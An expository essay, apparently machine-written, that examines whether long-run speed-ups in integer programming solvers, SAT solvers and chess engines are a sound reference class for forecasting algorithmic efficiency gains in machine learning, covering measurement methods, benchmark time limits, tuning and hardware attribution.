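# Are classical algorithm speed-ups a valid reference class for machine learning efficiency?

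## How efficiency gains are measured and what a reference class must share

A given machine learning result gets cheaper as chips deliver more arithmetic per dollar and as researchers find methods that need less arithmetic. The second kind of gain, called algorithmic progress, may well be the larger one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in hardware at about 1.3× a year and in algorithms at about 3×.

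Most direct measurements of this kind in machine learning date from 2020 or later. Older parts of computing have much longer records. Programs for integer programming (finding the best whole-number solution under a set of constraints), logic problems and chess have improved for decades on problems that stayed the same. A forecast that treats the machine learning figures as a continuation of that record uses the classical cases as a reference class, a set of past cases assumed to resemble the new one in the ways that matter. Critics doubt the resemblance because in machine learning the goal changes over time, better data can substitute for computation, and researchers measure the gains on increasingly large training runs.

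### Speed-ups, doubling times and compute-equivalent gains

A speed-up is the ratio of the computation two methods need to produce the same result. To sort a list of n names, many simple methods need on the order of n² steps, while quicksort, which dates from 1962, needs about n log n on average. Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 100 times fewer steps for a thousand names and 50,000 times fewer for a million. It is easy to check that both methods did the same job, since a list is either in order or it isn't. Sorting is a fixed problem, meaning that the inputs and the standard of success stay the same while the algorithms change. A single input, such as a particular list, is called an instance.

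Efficiency gains are harder to measure in machine learning than in classical algorithms, because the answers are approximate and researchers usually report a new record score without the computation used to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) proposed adapting the classical approach by choosing a target level of performance that old and new methods must both reach, then counting the computation each one needs to reach it.

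Hernandez and Brown counted the computation used in training. During training, a model makes predictions on examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, to make the next predictions slightly better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For an image classifier, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the FLOP per training image by the number of images in one pass through the dataset and by the number of passes. Their target was a percentage of correct answers. For language models, the target is more often a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

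Comparing the resources needed to reach a given score avoids a problem with comparing scores, where equal gains can mean very different reductions in error. A rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% and a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% are both five points, but the first cuts errors roughly in half and the second cuts them about 500-fold.

Suppose the old method needs C_old operations to hit the target and the new one needs C_new. The gain is G = C_old / C_new. If the methods lie t months apart, the doubling time, in which the computation needed for the same result halves, is

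T = t / log₂ G.

The best-known figure from Hernandez and Brown is a 44-fold fall, between 2012 and 2019, in the computation needed to match the image classifier AlexNet. That is about 5.5 doublings of efficiency (log₂ 44) in 84 months, or one every 15 to 16 months, which is a growth rate of about 72% a year. The usual comparison is with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over the same seven years, that gives 3.5 doublings, or an 11-fold increase.

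A doubling time reflects only the total gain and the length of the period. A single 44-fold gain in 2015, with no other progress, would give the same doubling time of 15 or 16 months as steady improvement, but it would be a much worse basis for extrapolation.

The comparison can also be made in the other direction, by measuring how much more compute the old method would need to match the new result. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) called this the compute-equivalent gain and explained how to estimate it.

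1. Measure the performance p of a model that used training compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model that used the same C, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the unimproved method would reach p*.
4. The gain is C′/C.

If the unimproved model would need five times the compute to match the improved one, the gain is 5. This assumes both models are trained optimally, because a badly tuned baseline makes any improvement look bigger. Davidson and colleagues were considering techniques that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They cautioned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be worth as much overall as five times the compute.

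Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, applied the idea to training methods and let the gain vary with compute. They define the gain f(C) as the number for which the new method, using C/f(C) compute, matches the old method, or reference algorithm, using C. A single multiplier describes the improvement at every level of compute only if f is constant. Otherwise the gain is scale-dependent, and a multiplier means little without the level of compute at which it was measured.

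### The pattern under test

In 2010, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) points out that the Council's evidence came from one kind of program, linear solvers.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers Boolean satisfiability (SAT, deciding whether a logical formula can be true), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace called the work a collection of first glances and drew on easily found competition results, rating lists and software vendors' own tests. In some cases the programs had run on the same or similar hardware, so she could take the improvement directly from the results. Elsewhere she used what was in effect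 a residual method, subtracting an estimate of hardware's contribution from overall progress. For chess and Go, she estimated how much playing strength a doubling of hardware adds and credited the rest to software. Whatever the hardware estimate misses is then counted as algorithmic progress.

In 2013, Grace found that algorithmic gains had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, and fairly smooth on the scale of years. Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, with hardware responsible for around half. Gains in physics simulations were also split about evenly between hardware and algorithms. The largest number that anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, but computing power rose ten-thousand-fold in the same period, and Grace could not say how much of the growth it explained. For machine learning she had mostly accuracy percentages,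 which showed steeply diminishing returns outside a few vision tasks. The 50 to 100% estimate therefore comes essentially from the classical domains and was not a finding about machine learning.

Grace warned that many such estimates are optimistic and unrepresentative, because people notice and report the problems that improve fast, and because easily measured qualities may improve faster than others. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the figure "with low confidence" and added no new analysis.

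If "as large" refers to the number of doublings, and hardware doubles every two years, the pattern implies that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to four years. The AlexNet doubling time is shorter, though of the same general order.

Hernandez and Brown noted that others had seen comparable progress over decades in chess, Go, SAT solving and operations research. They suggested that these, like AI systems, are all "optimization problems of interest", and that such problems perhaps have an algorithmic Moore's law. By their reasoning, long-run exponential progress in AI is more plausible if their seven-year measurement extends an older trend than if it stands alone. They called the question open, and expected similar rates only on similar tasks with comparable investment. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also groups deep learning with linear programming, SAT solving and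 game playing, and describes the gains in these domains as often equivalent to doubling the available compute every one to two years, with wide variation between domains.

*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that algorithms keep pace with hardware because there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore on current machines, and each generation of hardware lets researchers try more of them. If so, classical algorithms and machine learning improve for the same reason, which is a much better basis for grouping them than a similar growth rate. The post uses this explanation to make the testable prediction that parallel algorithms should keep improving as fast as before, since parallel hardware has kept improving while serial hardware has slowed.

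### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and a forecast changes with the class one picks. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman discussed the example of a film director's next film, which could be compared with the director's earlier films or with other films of the same genre. Kahneman saw no single answer. He passed on advice, which he attributed to the Oxford planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, to pick several classes and look at the statistics of each. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought.

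Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to assemble 113 families of algorithms, each containing the known methods for one problem. Around half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced a method whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the input with one whose running time grows far more slowly. For inputs of a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year, doubling about every five years. Progress also came in large, infrequent jumps, unlike the smooth curves in Grace's domains. A forecaster who uses "important algorithms" as the reference class should therefore expect much less improvement than one who uses Grace's domains.

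There are two reasons not to rely on the larger sample alone. Sherry and Thompson counted an improvement only when it lowered the worst-case growth in computation, so a program that became much faster on the inputs people actually use, with no change in its worst case, would not count. They also included only exact algorithms with guaranteed answers, which excludes methods like neural network training.

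Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, examined 118 classical problems and found that only about 20% had gained substantially from giving up exactness, though some of those gained enormously. They argue that if classical problems are representative of the tasks people want solved, there is reason to doubt that deep learning will find good approximations for all of those tasks. This argument is more relevant to which functions a network can learn reliably than to how fast the compute needed to reach a given accuracy falls once a network has reached it.

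The reference class "optimization problems of interest" has a different weakness. Hernandez and Brown say that all their measurements are of tasks that have received heavy investment and on which capabilities are generally agreed to have improved a lot. They also note that well-funded problems may be biased towards those on which the field is advancing. A class that includes only problems with large progress cannot be used to estimate how likely such progress is, but it can still be used to forecast how fast the computation needed for a problem falls once progress is under way.

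Forecasters sometimes apply a stricter test, which requires the new case to differ from the members of the class no more than they differ from each other. Otherwise the comparison is only an analogy. To apply the test here, we need to know which differences could change the rate of progress or the meaning of the measured gain. Three candidates come from the critics' objections.

### Three questions for every case

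Classical algorithms and machine learning differ in how fixed their targets are. An integer program has the same best solution in 2010 as in 1990, but machine learning benchmarks become less useful as systems master them. Hernandez and Brown found that systems took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, seven years on the image collection ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests. Researchers then turn to something harder, so a trend across successive benchmarks no longer describes one problem. Even when the target stays fixed, machine learning researchers normally choose it after somebody has reached it, so the measurement omits the progress that made the result possible. Hernandez and Brown think this omission is large, because scaling up an earlier game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, could in their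 view easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more.

A model gets its behaviour from its training data, so a cleaner or better-chosen dataset may let it reach the target with less computation, even with the same recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings). Whether or not this counts as algorithmic progress, sorting has no counterpart to it, because a sorting program receives only its list. The effect of data is also awkward to measure. Gundlach and colleagues observe that perplexity is relative to a dataset, which makes it hard to compare models across different data. Comparisons of published models usually mix the effects of data and recipe, but an experiment can isolate the recipe's effect by holding the data constant.

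And does the gain depend on the scale at which it is measured? Suppose that the loss, above some floor that no model can get under, falls in proportion to C^(−α) for the old method and C^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β).

With equal exponents, the gain is constant. If β is larger, the gain grows with the compute budget. One invention's gain might, for example, double with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models have grown 4.1× a year, which is a tenfold increase about every 20 months. Anyone who compared notable models using the invention with the old method would then record an efficiency doubling time of about 20 months, year after year, from that single invention.

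The gains from classical algorithms also depend on scale, so scale dependence alone does not set machine learning apart. Quicksort's advantage was 100-fold at a thousand names and 50,000-fold at a million. In Sherry and Thompson's data, the improvement in nearest-neighbour search (finding the stored item most similar to a given one) rises from 15× to about 4 million× as the input grows from a hundred items to a hundred million. The share of algorithm families that improved faster than hardware rises from 18% at a thousand items to 30% at a million and 43% at a billion. Studies differ in how far they control scale. A classical comparison can keep n at a million for forty years, and a machine learning study that holds the target at AlexNet's accuracy likewise keeps its training runs small. In a study that follows the frontier, the most capable models at each date, scale grows over time, so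 the effects of time and size become hard to separate.

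## Integer programming and SAT solvers on fixed problem sets

Among the classical cases, integer programming has the clearest record of progress. Companies sell solvers in numbered releases, and many old releases still run, so researchers can test old and new ones on the same problems. Hernandez and Brown give a gain of about 500,000× in 20 years, and they knew of no related field with more measured algorithmic progress over the same period. Their figure is the most impressive one supporting the idea that machine learning is continuing an older trend.

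### A small integer program

A mixed-integer program asks for the best value of a linear expression under linear constraints, with some or all of the variables restricted to whole numbers. Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y cabinets. A table earns 5 and takes 6 planks and 1 hour. A cabinet earns 4 and takes 4 planks and 2 hours. With 24 planks and 6 hours available, the problem is to

maximise 5x + 4y

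subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6, with x and y whole numbers, zero or more.

The standard method, branch and bound, starts by ignoring the whole-number rule. What remains is a linear program, which is much easier, and its best answer is 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets for a profit of 21. Nobody can sell half a cabinet, but now we know that no whole-number plan earns more than 21. The solver then splits the problem in two. With at least two cabinets, the best plan earns 18. With at most one, the linear program suggests 3⅓ tables and a profit of 20⅔, so the solver splits again, and finds that three tables or fewer earn at most 19 while four tables and no cabinets earn 20. No other branch can reach 20, so the search is over. (Rounding the first answer down to 3 tables and 1 cabinet would have given only 19.)

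This took five linear programs, each a node in a search tree. Trees for real problems can be far larger. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010), an edition of the standard public library of test problems, includes 52 problems on which good solvers tend to build trees of a million nodes or more.

Most of the progress in solvers has come from making the tree smaller. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that every whole-number plan satisfies but some fractional plans violate. In the workshop, halving the plank constraint gives 3x + 2y ≤ 12, and adding the hours constraint gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, so x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, their sum can't be more than 4. With x + y ≤ 4 added, the linear program's solution is four tables and no cabinets, so the solver doesn't need to branch. Presolve simplifies the problem before the search begins. If the workshop also had a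 rule against making more than ten tables, presolve would delete it, because the planks already limit the number to four.

The caption under Hernandez and Brown's graph describes mixed-integer problems as a subset of linear programming, which is the wrong way round. A linear program is a mixed-integer program in which no variable has to be a whole number, so mixed-integer programming is the more general problem. It is also harder. Mathematicians have known since 1979 that linear programs can be solved in time that grows polynomially with their size, whereas solving a mixed-integer program by branch and bound can take exponential time. The mistake doesn't affect the measurements, but the two problems have had different histories, so a forecaster shouldn't use one in place of the other.

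### Bixby's test

The measurements come from *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012). In late 2007, Bixby picked 1,892 representative models from a library of real problems that he and others had gathered from universities and companies over almost twenty years. He recompiled twelve releases of the commercial solver CPLEX, from version 1.2 (1991) to version 11 (2007), and ran every model on every release, using identical machines. He stopped any run at 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours.

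Bixby then compared each release with the next. For each pair, he took the models that at least one of the two had solved, divided the old solve time by the new one, and took the geometric mean of these ratios. A run that hit the limit counted as 30,000 seconds. Multiplying the results for all the pairs gave a speed-up of over 29,000×.

That part of the test covered only CPLEX. The first release of Gurobi, a rival solver, came out in 2009 and was about as fast as CPLEX 11 on public benchmarks. By version 5.0, Gurobi was 16.2× faster than its first release, according to the company's own measurements. Multiplying 29,000 by 16.2 gives about 470,000, which Hernandez and Brown rounded to 500,000. They plotted the speed-up by release date and found that speed had doubled every 13 months, while Moore's law would have given about 1,500× over the same period. They state in the caption that progress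 is based on the total time spent on all the problems. The slowest models would have dominated a total, whereas Bixby's geometric means give every model equal weight.

Hernandez and Brown also warned that Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi and had an incentive to show a lot of progress. He did, but most of the gain was in CPLEX, which was by then a competitor's product, and other people have also measured large gains. The way Bixby combined the numbers is a bigger concern.

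Hernandez and Brown called the 13-month trend surprisingly consistent and attributed its smoothness partly to averaging over many problems of different difficulty. Gains from individual releases were less even. CPLEX 2.1 was about 3.1 times as fast as 1.2, version 3.0 gained nearly 5.5×, and version 6.5, in 1998, gained more than 10×. According to Bixby, the 1998 gain came about because researchers had published useful ideas for some thirty years, and the commercial codes had used almost none of them until the CPLEX developers set out to add as many as they could. A field can use up such a backlog only once. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimated speed-up of 780,000× from 1991 to 2015. If that continues Bixby's chain, solvers gained only about 1.7× in the last three years of that period, a doubling time of around four years.

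Linear programming progressed even more unevenly. In the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work on the main algorithm, people in the field generally thought little room for improvement remained. Between 1988 and 2004, CPLEX's linear programming code became 3,300 times faster on a fixed machine, but in 2012 Bixby reported essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms since 2004. Extrapolating from the preceding years would have produced poor forecasts in both 1988 and 2004, the first far too low and the second far too high.

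### Time limits and newly solved problems

Three invented instances show what a time limit does to these averages.

| Instance | Old solver without a limit | New solver | Real gain | Gain with a 30,000 s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 s | 30 s | 100× | 100× |
| B | 3,000,000 s | 300 s | 10,000× | 100× |
| C | runs out of memory | 3,000 s | no finite value | 10× |

On B, the old solver would have needed about five weeks. The test stops it after 30,000 seconds (about eight hours) and records that as its time, so a 10,000× speed-up is recorded as 100×. The true geometric mean speed-up across A and B is 1,000×, but the measured one is 100×. This is why Hernandez and Brown think the time limit makes the overall estimate conservative.

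The old solver never solves C, so it has no time to compare with the new solver's. The table's 10× uses the time limit in place of the old time, and a limit of 300,000 seconds would make it 100×. Including C lowers the measured average for all three instances to 46×, even though the new solver made the most difference on C.

Bixby's method of chaining comparisons between successive releases can give a larger speed-up than comparing the old and new releases directly. Suppose an intermediate release solves A in 300 seconds and B in 3,000 seconds but fails on C. Bixby's rule excludes C from the earlier comparison because neither release solved it, and A and B each gain 10×. In the later comparison, all three instances gain 10×. The chain therefore gives 10 × 10 = 100×, while a direct comparison of the old and new releases on the same runs gives 46×.

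The discrepancy in the real data is far larger. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 directly with CPLEX 11.0 on 1,734 problems and found a geometric mean speed-up of 67.9×. Bixby's chain between the same two releases gives 29,000×. No direct comparison with a limit of 30,000 seconds could plausibly have given such a high figure, because the solving time for nearly every model would have had to fall from the limit to about one second.

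Lodi's figure must be much too low, because the time limit cut off most of the old times. With that limit, CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15.0% of a similar set of 1,852 problems, while version 11.0 solved 67.1%. It is harder to say whether Bixby's figure is too high or too low. Each step in his chain is an average over the models that solvers could handle at the time, and that group grew from release to release. Models that had become easy stopped gaining much, while new ones entered when they were first solved. Perhaps few individual models gained the full 29,000×, which Bixby himself called a projected improvement. So even with a fixed list of problems and fixed hardware, the best-known classical speed-up depends partly on which problems solvers could handle at each release.

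### Hardware and algorithms from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues calculated a speed-up only for problems that both old and new solvers could finish, and counted the newly solved problems separately. For each problem, they compared the fastest result from a group of old solvers with the fastest from a group of new ones, rather than following one product. The old group had CPLEX, Xpress and, for linear programs, MOSEK, in releases from 2000 to 2003. The new group had later releases of all three, plus Gurobi and, for linear programs, COPT.

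To measure the speed-up from hardware alone, Koch and colleagues used CPLEX's code for network flow problems, which took exactly the same number of steps in the old and new releases. They ran it on a Pentium III from around 2000 and on a modern desktop processor. The modern machine was about 20 times as fast on average, but keeping its other cores busy halved this advantage.

When both groups of solvers ran on the modern machine, better algorithms alone made solving linear programs about 9 times faster and mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster. With the hardware speed-up included, the totals are about 180 times and 1,000 times. The 50-fold figure comes from the 105 of 339 problems that both groups could solve within 24 hours.

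For 149 of the 240 benchmark problems in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, no speed-up can be calculated because the old solvers could not finish within a day, even on the modern machine. The new ones solved those 149 in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives 830×, but Koch and colleagues considered that number misleading and left it out of their result. They also showed that a single combined score is easy to inflate. For the same solvers on the 2017 problems, the average speed-up was 37× with a one-hour limit, 335× with a 24-hour limit, and 1,647× with a common scoring rule that counts each failure as ten times the limit.

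When one very large linear program was published in January 2008, no code could solve it. In April 2009 CPLEX solved it after 139 days, and modern codes on a large 88-core machine later took 16.5 hours, a gain of about 200× from software and hardware together. Koch and colleagues call the earlier step, from no solution to a solution, "infinite progress". They find that for mixed-integer programs, the first solution typically comes almost always from better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both cut the solving time until the problem is easy, after which any further gains come mostly from hardware.

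The gains also vary enormously between problems. On one instance, the search tree shrank from 28,354 nodes to one, and the solving time fell from over 32 hours to under 3 seconds, including the effect of changing machines. On another, the tree shrank by little more than half, and the total speed-up was 57×. Five problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved in 2020, despite a lot of effort.

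Converting these results into doubling times shows how much the method and the period matter.

| Problems and period | Comparison | Gain from algorithms | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer, 1991–2007 | chain of CPLEX releases (Bixby) | 29,000× | 13 months |
| Mixed-integer, 1991–2007 | CPLEX 1.2 against 11.0 (Lodi) | 67.9× | 32 months |
| Mixed-integer, 2001–2020 | problems that both groups solved (Koch and colleagues) | 50× | 42 months |
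| Linear, 1988–2004 | CPLEX releases (Bixby) | 3,300× | 16 months |
| Linear, 2001–2020 | problems that both groups solved (Koch and colleagues) | 9× | 76 months |

AlexNet's doubling time of about 16 months is close to Bixby's 13, but this is weaker evidence of a shared trend than it first appears, because the two were measured differently. Hernandez and Brown compared old and new methods directly, on a target that both could reach. The nearest classical equivalent is the 50× speed-up reported by Koch and colleagues, and efficiency at AlexNet's level doubled more than twice as fast as that. The periods differ, so some of the gap may be a real slowdown in integer programming since the 1990s.

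Moore's law also overstates how much hardware contributed. It implies a speed-up of roughly 1,000× between 2001 and 2020, but the old code ran only 20× faster on the newer hardware. Much of the growth in computing power came from extra processor cores, which a program can use only if somebody redesigns it. Parallel cores help mostly by processing many nodes at once, while better algorithms leave fewer nodes to process, so Koch and colleagues think the two kinds of progress now partly work against each other.

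### The SAT time leap

A SAT instance is a list of conditions such as "a is true or b is false", and the solver must find values for the variables that satisfy every condition, or prove that none exist. Solvers in the early 1990s set one variable at a time, followed the consequences, and backed up when they hit a contradiction. Around 2000, conflict-driven clause learning became the dominant method. When a solver using this method reaches a contradiction, it identifies which of its choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination everywhere else in the search.

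Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared two decades of progress in software and hardware. They ran three old solvers (from 1996, 2001 and 2003) on a computer from 2019, and three new ones (from 2016 and 2019) on a Pentium III from 1999. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 instances. The table gives the number of instances solved. "Any of the three" counts instances that at least one solver in the group solved.

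| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, any of the three | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, any of the three | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better on average than old software on the new machine, though each group as a whole solved 124 problems. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms have been at least as important for SAT as hardware, which fits Grace's broader finding that the two contribute on a similar scale.

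The same numbers show why it is hard to divide the credit between hardware and software. Starting from 87 instances, either upgrade alone adds 37, but both together add 111. If we upgrade the hardware first, we credit it with 37 instances and the software with 74. If we upgrade the software first, the shares are reversed. A residual method implicitly credits hardware first. The combined total of 198 is also almost the whole set, so the test could hardly have registered any more progress from the combination.

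How much a faster machine helps also depends on the program. The 1996 solver went from 73 solved instances to 76 when it moved to the 2019 machine, while the 2003 solver went from 37 to 93. The winner of a 2019 solver competition did worst of the three new solvers on the old machine, solving 77 instances. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. They also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented methods from several eras in a uniform style. His version of the older backtracking method, without preprocessing, solved 6 instances on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while his clause-learning version went from 31 to 98. Twenty years of hardware progress therefore didn't help the older method unless the algorithm was changed or the instances were simplified first. With preprocessing,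 it solved 45 instances on the new machine.

The choice of instances limits what we can conclude from this experiment. Fichte and colleagues wanted problems that were hard enough to be interesting but within reach of old solvers on old hardware. They rejected a set from the early 1990s because almost all of it was easy for a modern solver, and recent competition problems because many were too large for the old computer. This excluded many problems on which the new solvers would have had their biggest advantage. But developers had widely used the chosen set to tune their solvers, which favours the newer ones. The results are also counts of solved instances, so they don't give a speed-up or doubling time.

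The regular SAT competitions, in which many solvers attempt the same published instances on the same machines, provide a way to measure the rate of progress. Grace looked at 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The best solve time fell by about 19% a year, so speed doubled roughly every 3.3 years. The rate was 13% a year in the first two years and 36% in the next two, though the 2011 machine was slightly different. Solve times fell by 24% a year for instances that initially took over 100 seconds and by 9% for those that took under a second. Grace found much faster progress in retrospective surveys, but considered competitions more trustworthy because the survey problems were picked afterwards to illustrate progress. The competition doubling time of about 40 months is fairly close to the 42 months that Koch and colleagues'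 results imply for integer programming.

### Newer solvers and GPUs

Progress has continued since 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that algorithms and hardware together have made mixed-integer solvers three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s, and attributes this to decades of small improvements rather than any single technique. The lower end of that range is the 1,000× speed-up that Koch and colleagues measured.

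MIPLIB labels an instance "easy" when a standard solver can finish it within an hour on an ordinary computer of the day. In 2024 MIPLIB changed the status of 30 instances from its 2017 edition, more than half of them to easy. Koch and colleagues' new solvers had all failed to finish one of these, splice1k1, within six hours. Because the label depends on current computers as well as solvers, the changes don't show how much of the improvement was algorithmic.

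Solver developers were late to adopt graphics processors (GPUs), the chips behind the growth of machine learning. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them, because GPUs are best at dense blocks of arithmetic and solvers mostly handle tables in which most entries are zero. Since then, GPUs have become more useful for linear programs. That could also speed up integer programming, especially on problems where solving a hard initial linear program takes most of the time.

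GPUs also make it harder to hold the hardware fixed. Bixby could run every CPLEX release on identical machines, but a GPU solver and a traditional one need different chips. GAMS's *Expanding the focus introducing the MIPfeas benchmark* (2026) deals with this by running all solvers on one small computer that contains both a GPU and a conventional processor. The benchmark scores solvers on the primal integral, which rewards finding good solutions early, even if the solver never proves that one is the best. A gain on this benchmark would therefore not extend the series of speed-ups that Bixby and Koch et al. measured, because their tests required solvers to finish with a proof.

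### How fixed are the problem sets?

Each problem instance is fixed, but the collections of instances change. MIPLIB first appeared in 1992, with new editions in 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017, and *MIPLIB 2024 Submission Now Open* invited contributions to another. Old editions become too easy as solvers improve. When the 2003 edition came out, 22 of its 60 instances were easy, three were hard and 35 had no known optimal solution. By the end of 2010, only four still had no known optimal solution.

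Each edition also selects for problems of a certain difficulty. In slides on their study, Koch and colleagues list the rules for the 2017 benchmark set. At least one solver had to finish an instance within four hours, and at least half of the solvers had to take ten seconds or more. Speed-ups tend to be larger on harder problems, so this selection affects the average. In one comparison of CPLEX releases from 1997 and 2002, the mean speed-up was 12× over 758 instances, but 528× on those that had taken the older release more than 27 hours.

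Machine learning benchmarks are replaced in a similar way, but solver researchers can go back and run new solvers on old instances, or old solvers on new ones. Koch and colleagues did both and found no significant difference between the speed-ups on the 2010 and 2017 problems. Replacing the test set therefore does not seem to create the trend, at least for integer programming.

Tuning is harder to rule out. Koch and colleagues report considerable tuning to the 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, and accept that it may have led them to overestimate progress. Bixby's test may have a similar problem. Koch and colleagues, who compiled the 2010 edition, describe a collection of 1,852 models very similar to Bixby's as an internal test set for CPLEX. If the developers used those models during development, later releases had an advantage on them that would not carry over to a customer's new problem.

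Changing only a solver's settings can noticeably improve its results. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) describes a tool that automatically picks better settings for CPLEX 12.9 without changing its algorithms. In the reported comparison, CPLEX with these settings solved 232 of the 240 problems in the 2017 benchmark set, more than any other solver.

Grace had one piece of evidence that tuning isn't a large part of the trend in SAT. Competition organisers generate new random instances every year, so developers can't tune a solver to them individually, and she judged that progress had been greater on these than on the industrial and handcrafted instances that were reused. The support is moderate, since performance on the random instances improved by 12% a year on one of her measures and 29% on the other, compared with 19% for the reused ones. Developers can also tune a solver to a type of random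 problem without having seen the particular instance.

The best-known public comparison of optimization software has lost most of the leading commercial solvers. Mittelmann recounts in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* that IBM and FICO, the makers of CPLEX and Xpress, had their results removed after a dispute with Gurobi in 2018. Gurobi withdrew in August 2024 and MindOpt in December. Gurobi said it left because many test sets were too small and the administrators lacked the time and resources to detect over-tuning, particularly now that developers use machine learning to tune their solvers. Without these products in an independent test, estimates of recent progress in commercial solvers have to rely more on the vendors' own measurements, as the Gurobi part of the 500,000× figure already did.

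## Chess engines: fixed rules, relative ratings and learned evaluation

A solver can prove that its answer to an integer program is the best one. Chess must also have a best line of play, but the game is too large for anyone to work it out, so nobody knows how close a program comes to perfection. Programmers can measure a program's strength only by having it play opponents, so this classical case lacks a fixed standard for measuring progress, even though the rules haven't changed in the history of computer chess.

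### Ratings, search and evaluation

The Elo system converts results into ratings. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 rating points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. Only differences matter, since adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. The developers of Stockfish, a free program that has been among the strongest for more than a decade, warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare. They also warn that the gap between two programs depends on the thinking time and the starting positions.

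Draws reduce the rating differences between programs. In the developers' example, one program wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. That is a convincing victory, but its score of 58.5% corresponds to a rating lead of only about 60 points. Without the draws, the lead would be about 390 points.

A chess program, or engine, combines search with evaluation. It tries sequences of moves and replies to some depth, scores each resulting position, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. With ten possible moves per turn, looking four turns ahead means scoring 10,000 positions, and six turns a million. Because each extra level multiplies the work, playing strength rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power. Faster hardware lets an engine score more positions in the same time, while better software scores them more accurately or skips lines that look poor. At a depth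 of 50, Stockfish 15.1 effectively considers only about 1.5 moves per turn.

### The residual method

The residual method that Grace used for chess attributes E − kh Elo points per year to software, where E is the total gain in Elo per year, k is the gain from one doubling of hardware speed, and h is the number of hardware doublings per year.

Her figure for E was about 50 points a year over four decades. If hardware doubles every two years, h is 0.5. If k is 60, hardware accounts for 30 points a year and software for the other 20.

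To compare this with the solvers, we must convert the 20 points back into computation. Dividing by k gives E/k − h, which is a third of a doubling per year, or one doubling every three years. An error in k therefore affects the result twice, in the subtraction and in the conversion.

| Elo per hardware doubling | From hardware, per year | From software, per year | Software doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
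| 100 | 50 | 0 | no progress |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 3 years |
| 30 | 15 | 35 | 10 months |

All three values of k are plausible. Forum folklore put it at 60 points per doubling of processor speed. Experiments in the 1970s with the engine Belle found a gain of about 200 points for each extra level of search. Each level required roughly six times the speed, so a doubling was worth about 77 points. The gains shrank above a rating of 2,000. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its rating list to machines with twice the processor speed, four times the cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Grace used other comparisons to estimate how much the cores and the operating system had contributed, which left between 0 and 30 points for the doubled speed. The association also added a much stronger engine, Rybka 3, at about the same time, so the large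 jump at the top of its list came from both the new hardware and the new engine.

Grace concluded that the estimates were very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress. She could rule out that software had contributed almost nothing, because on equal hardware Rybka 4.1 was rated 210 points above Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006. That extreme would follow from the work of the chess programmers Levy and Newborn, who had matched the gains from 1978 to 1989 to deeper search on faster machines.

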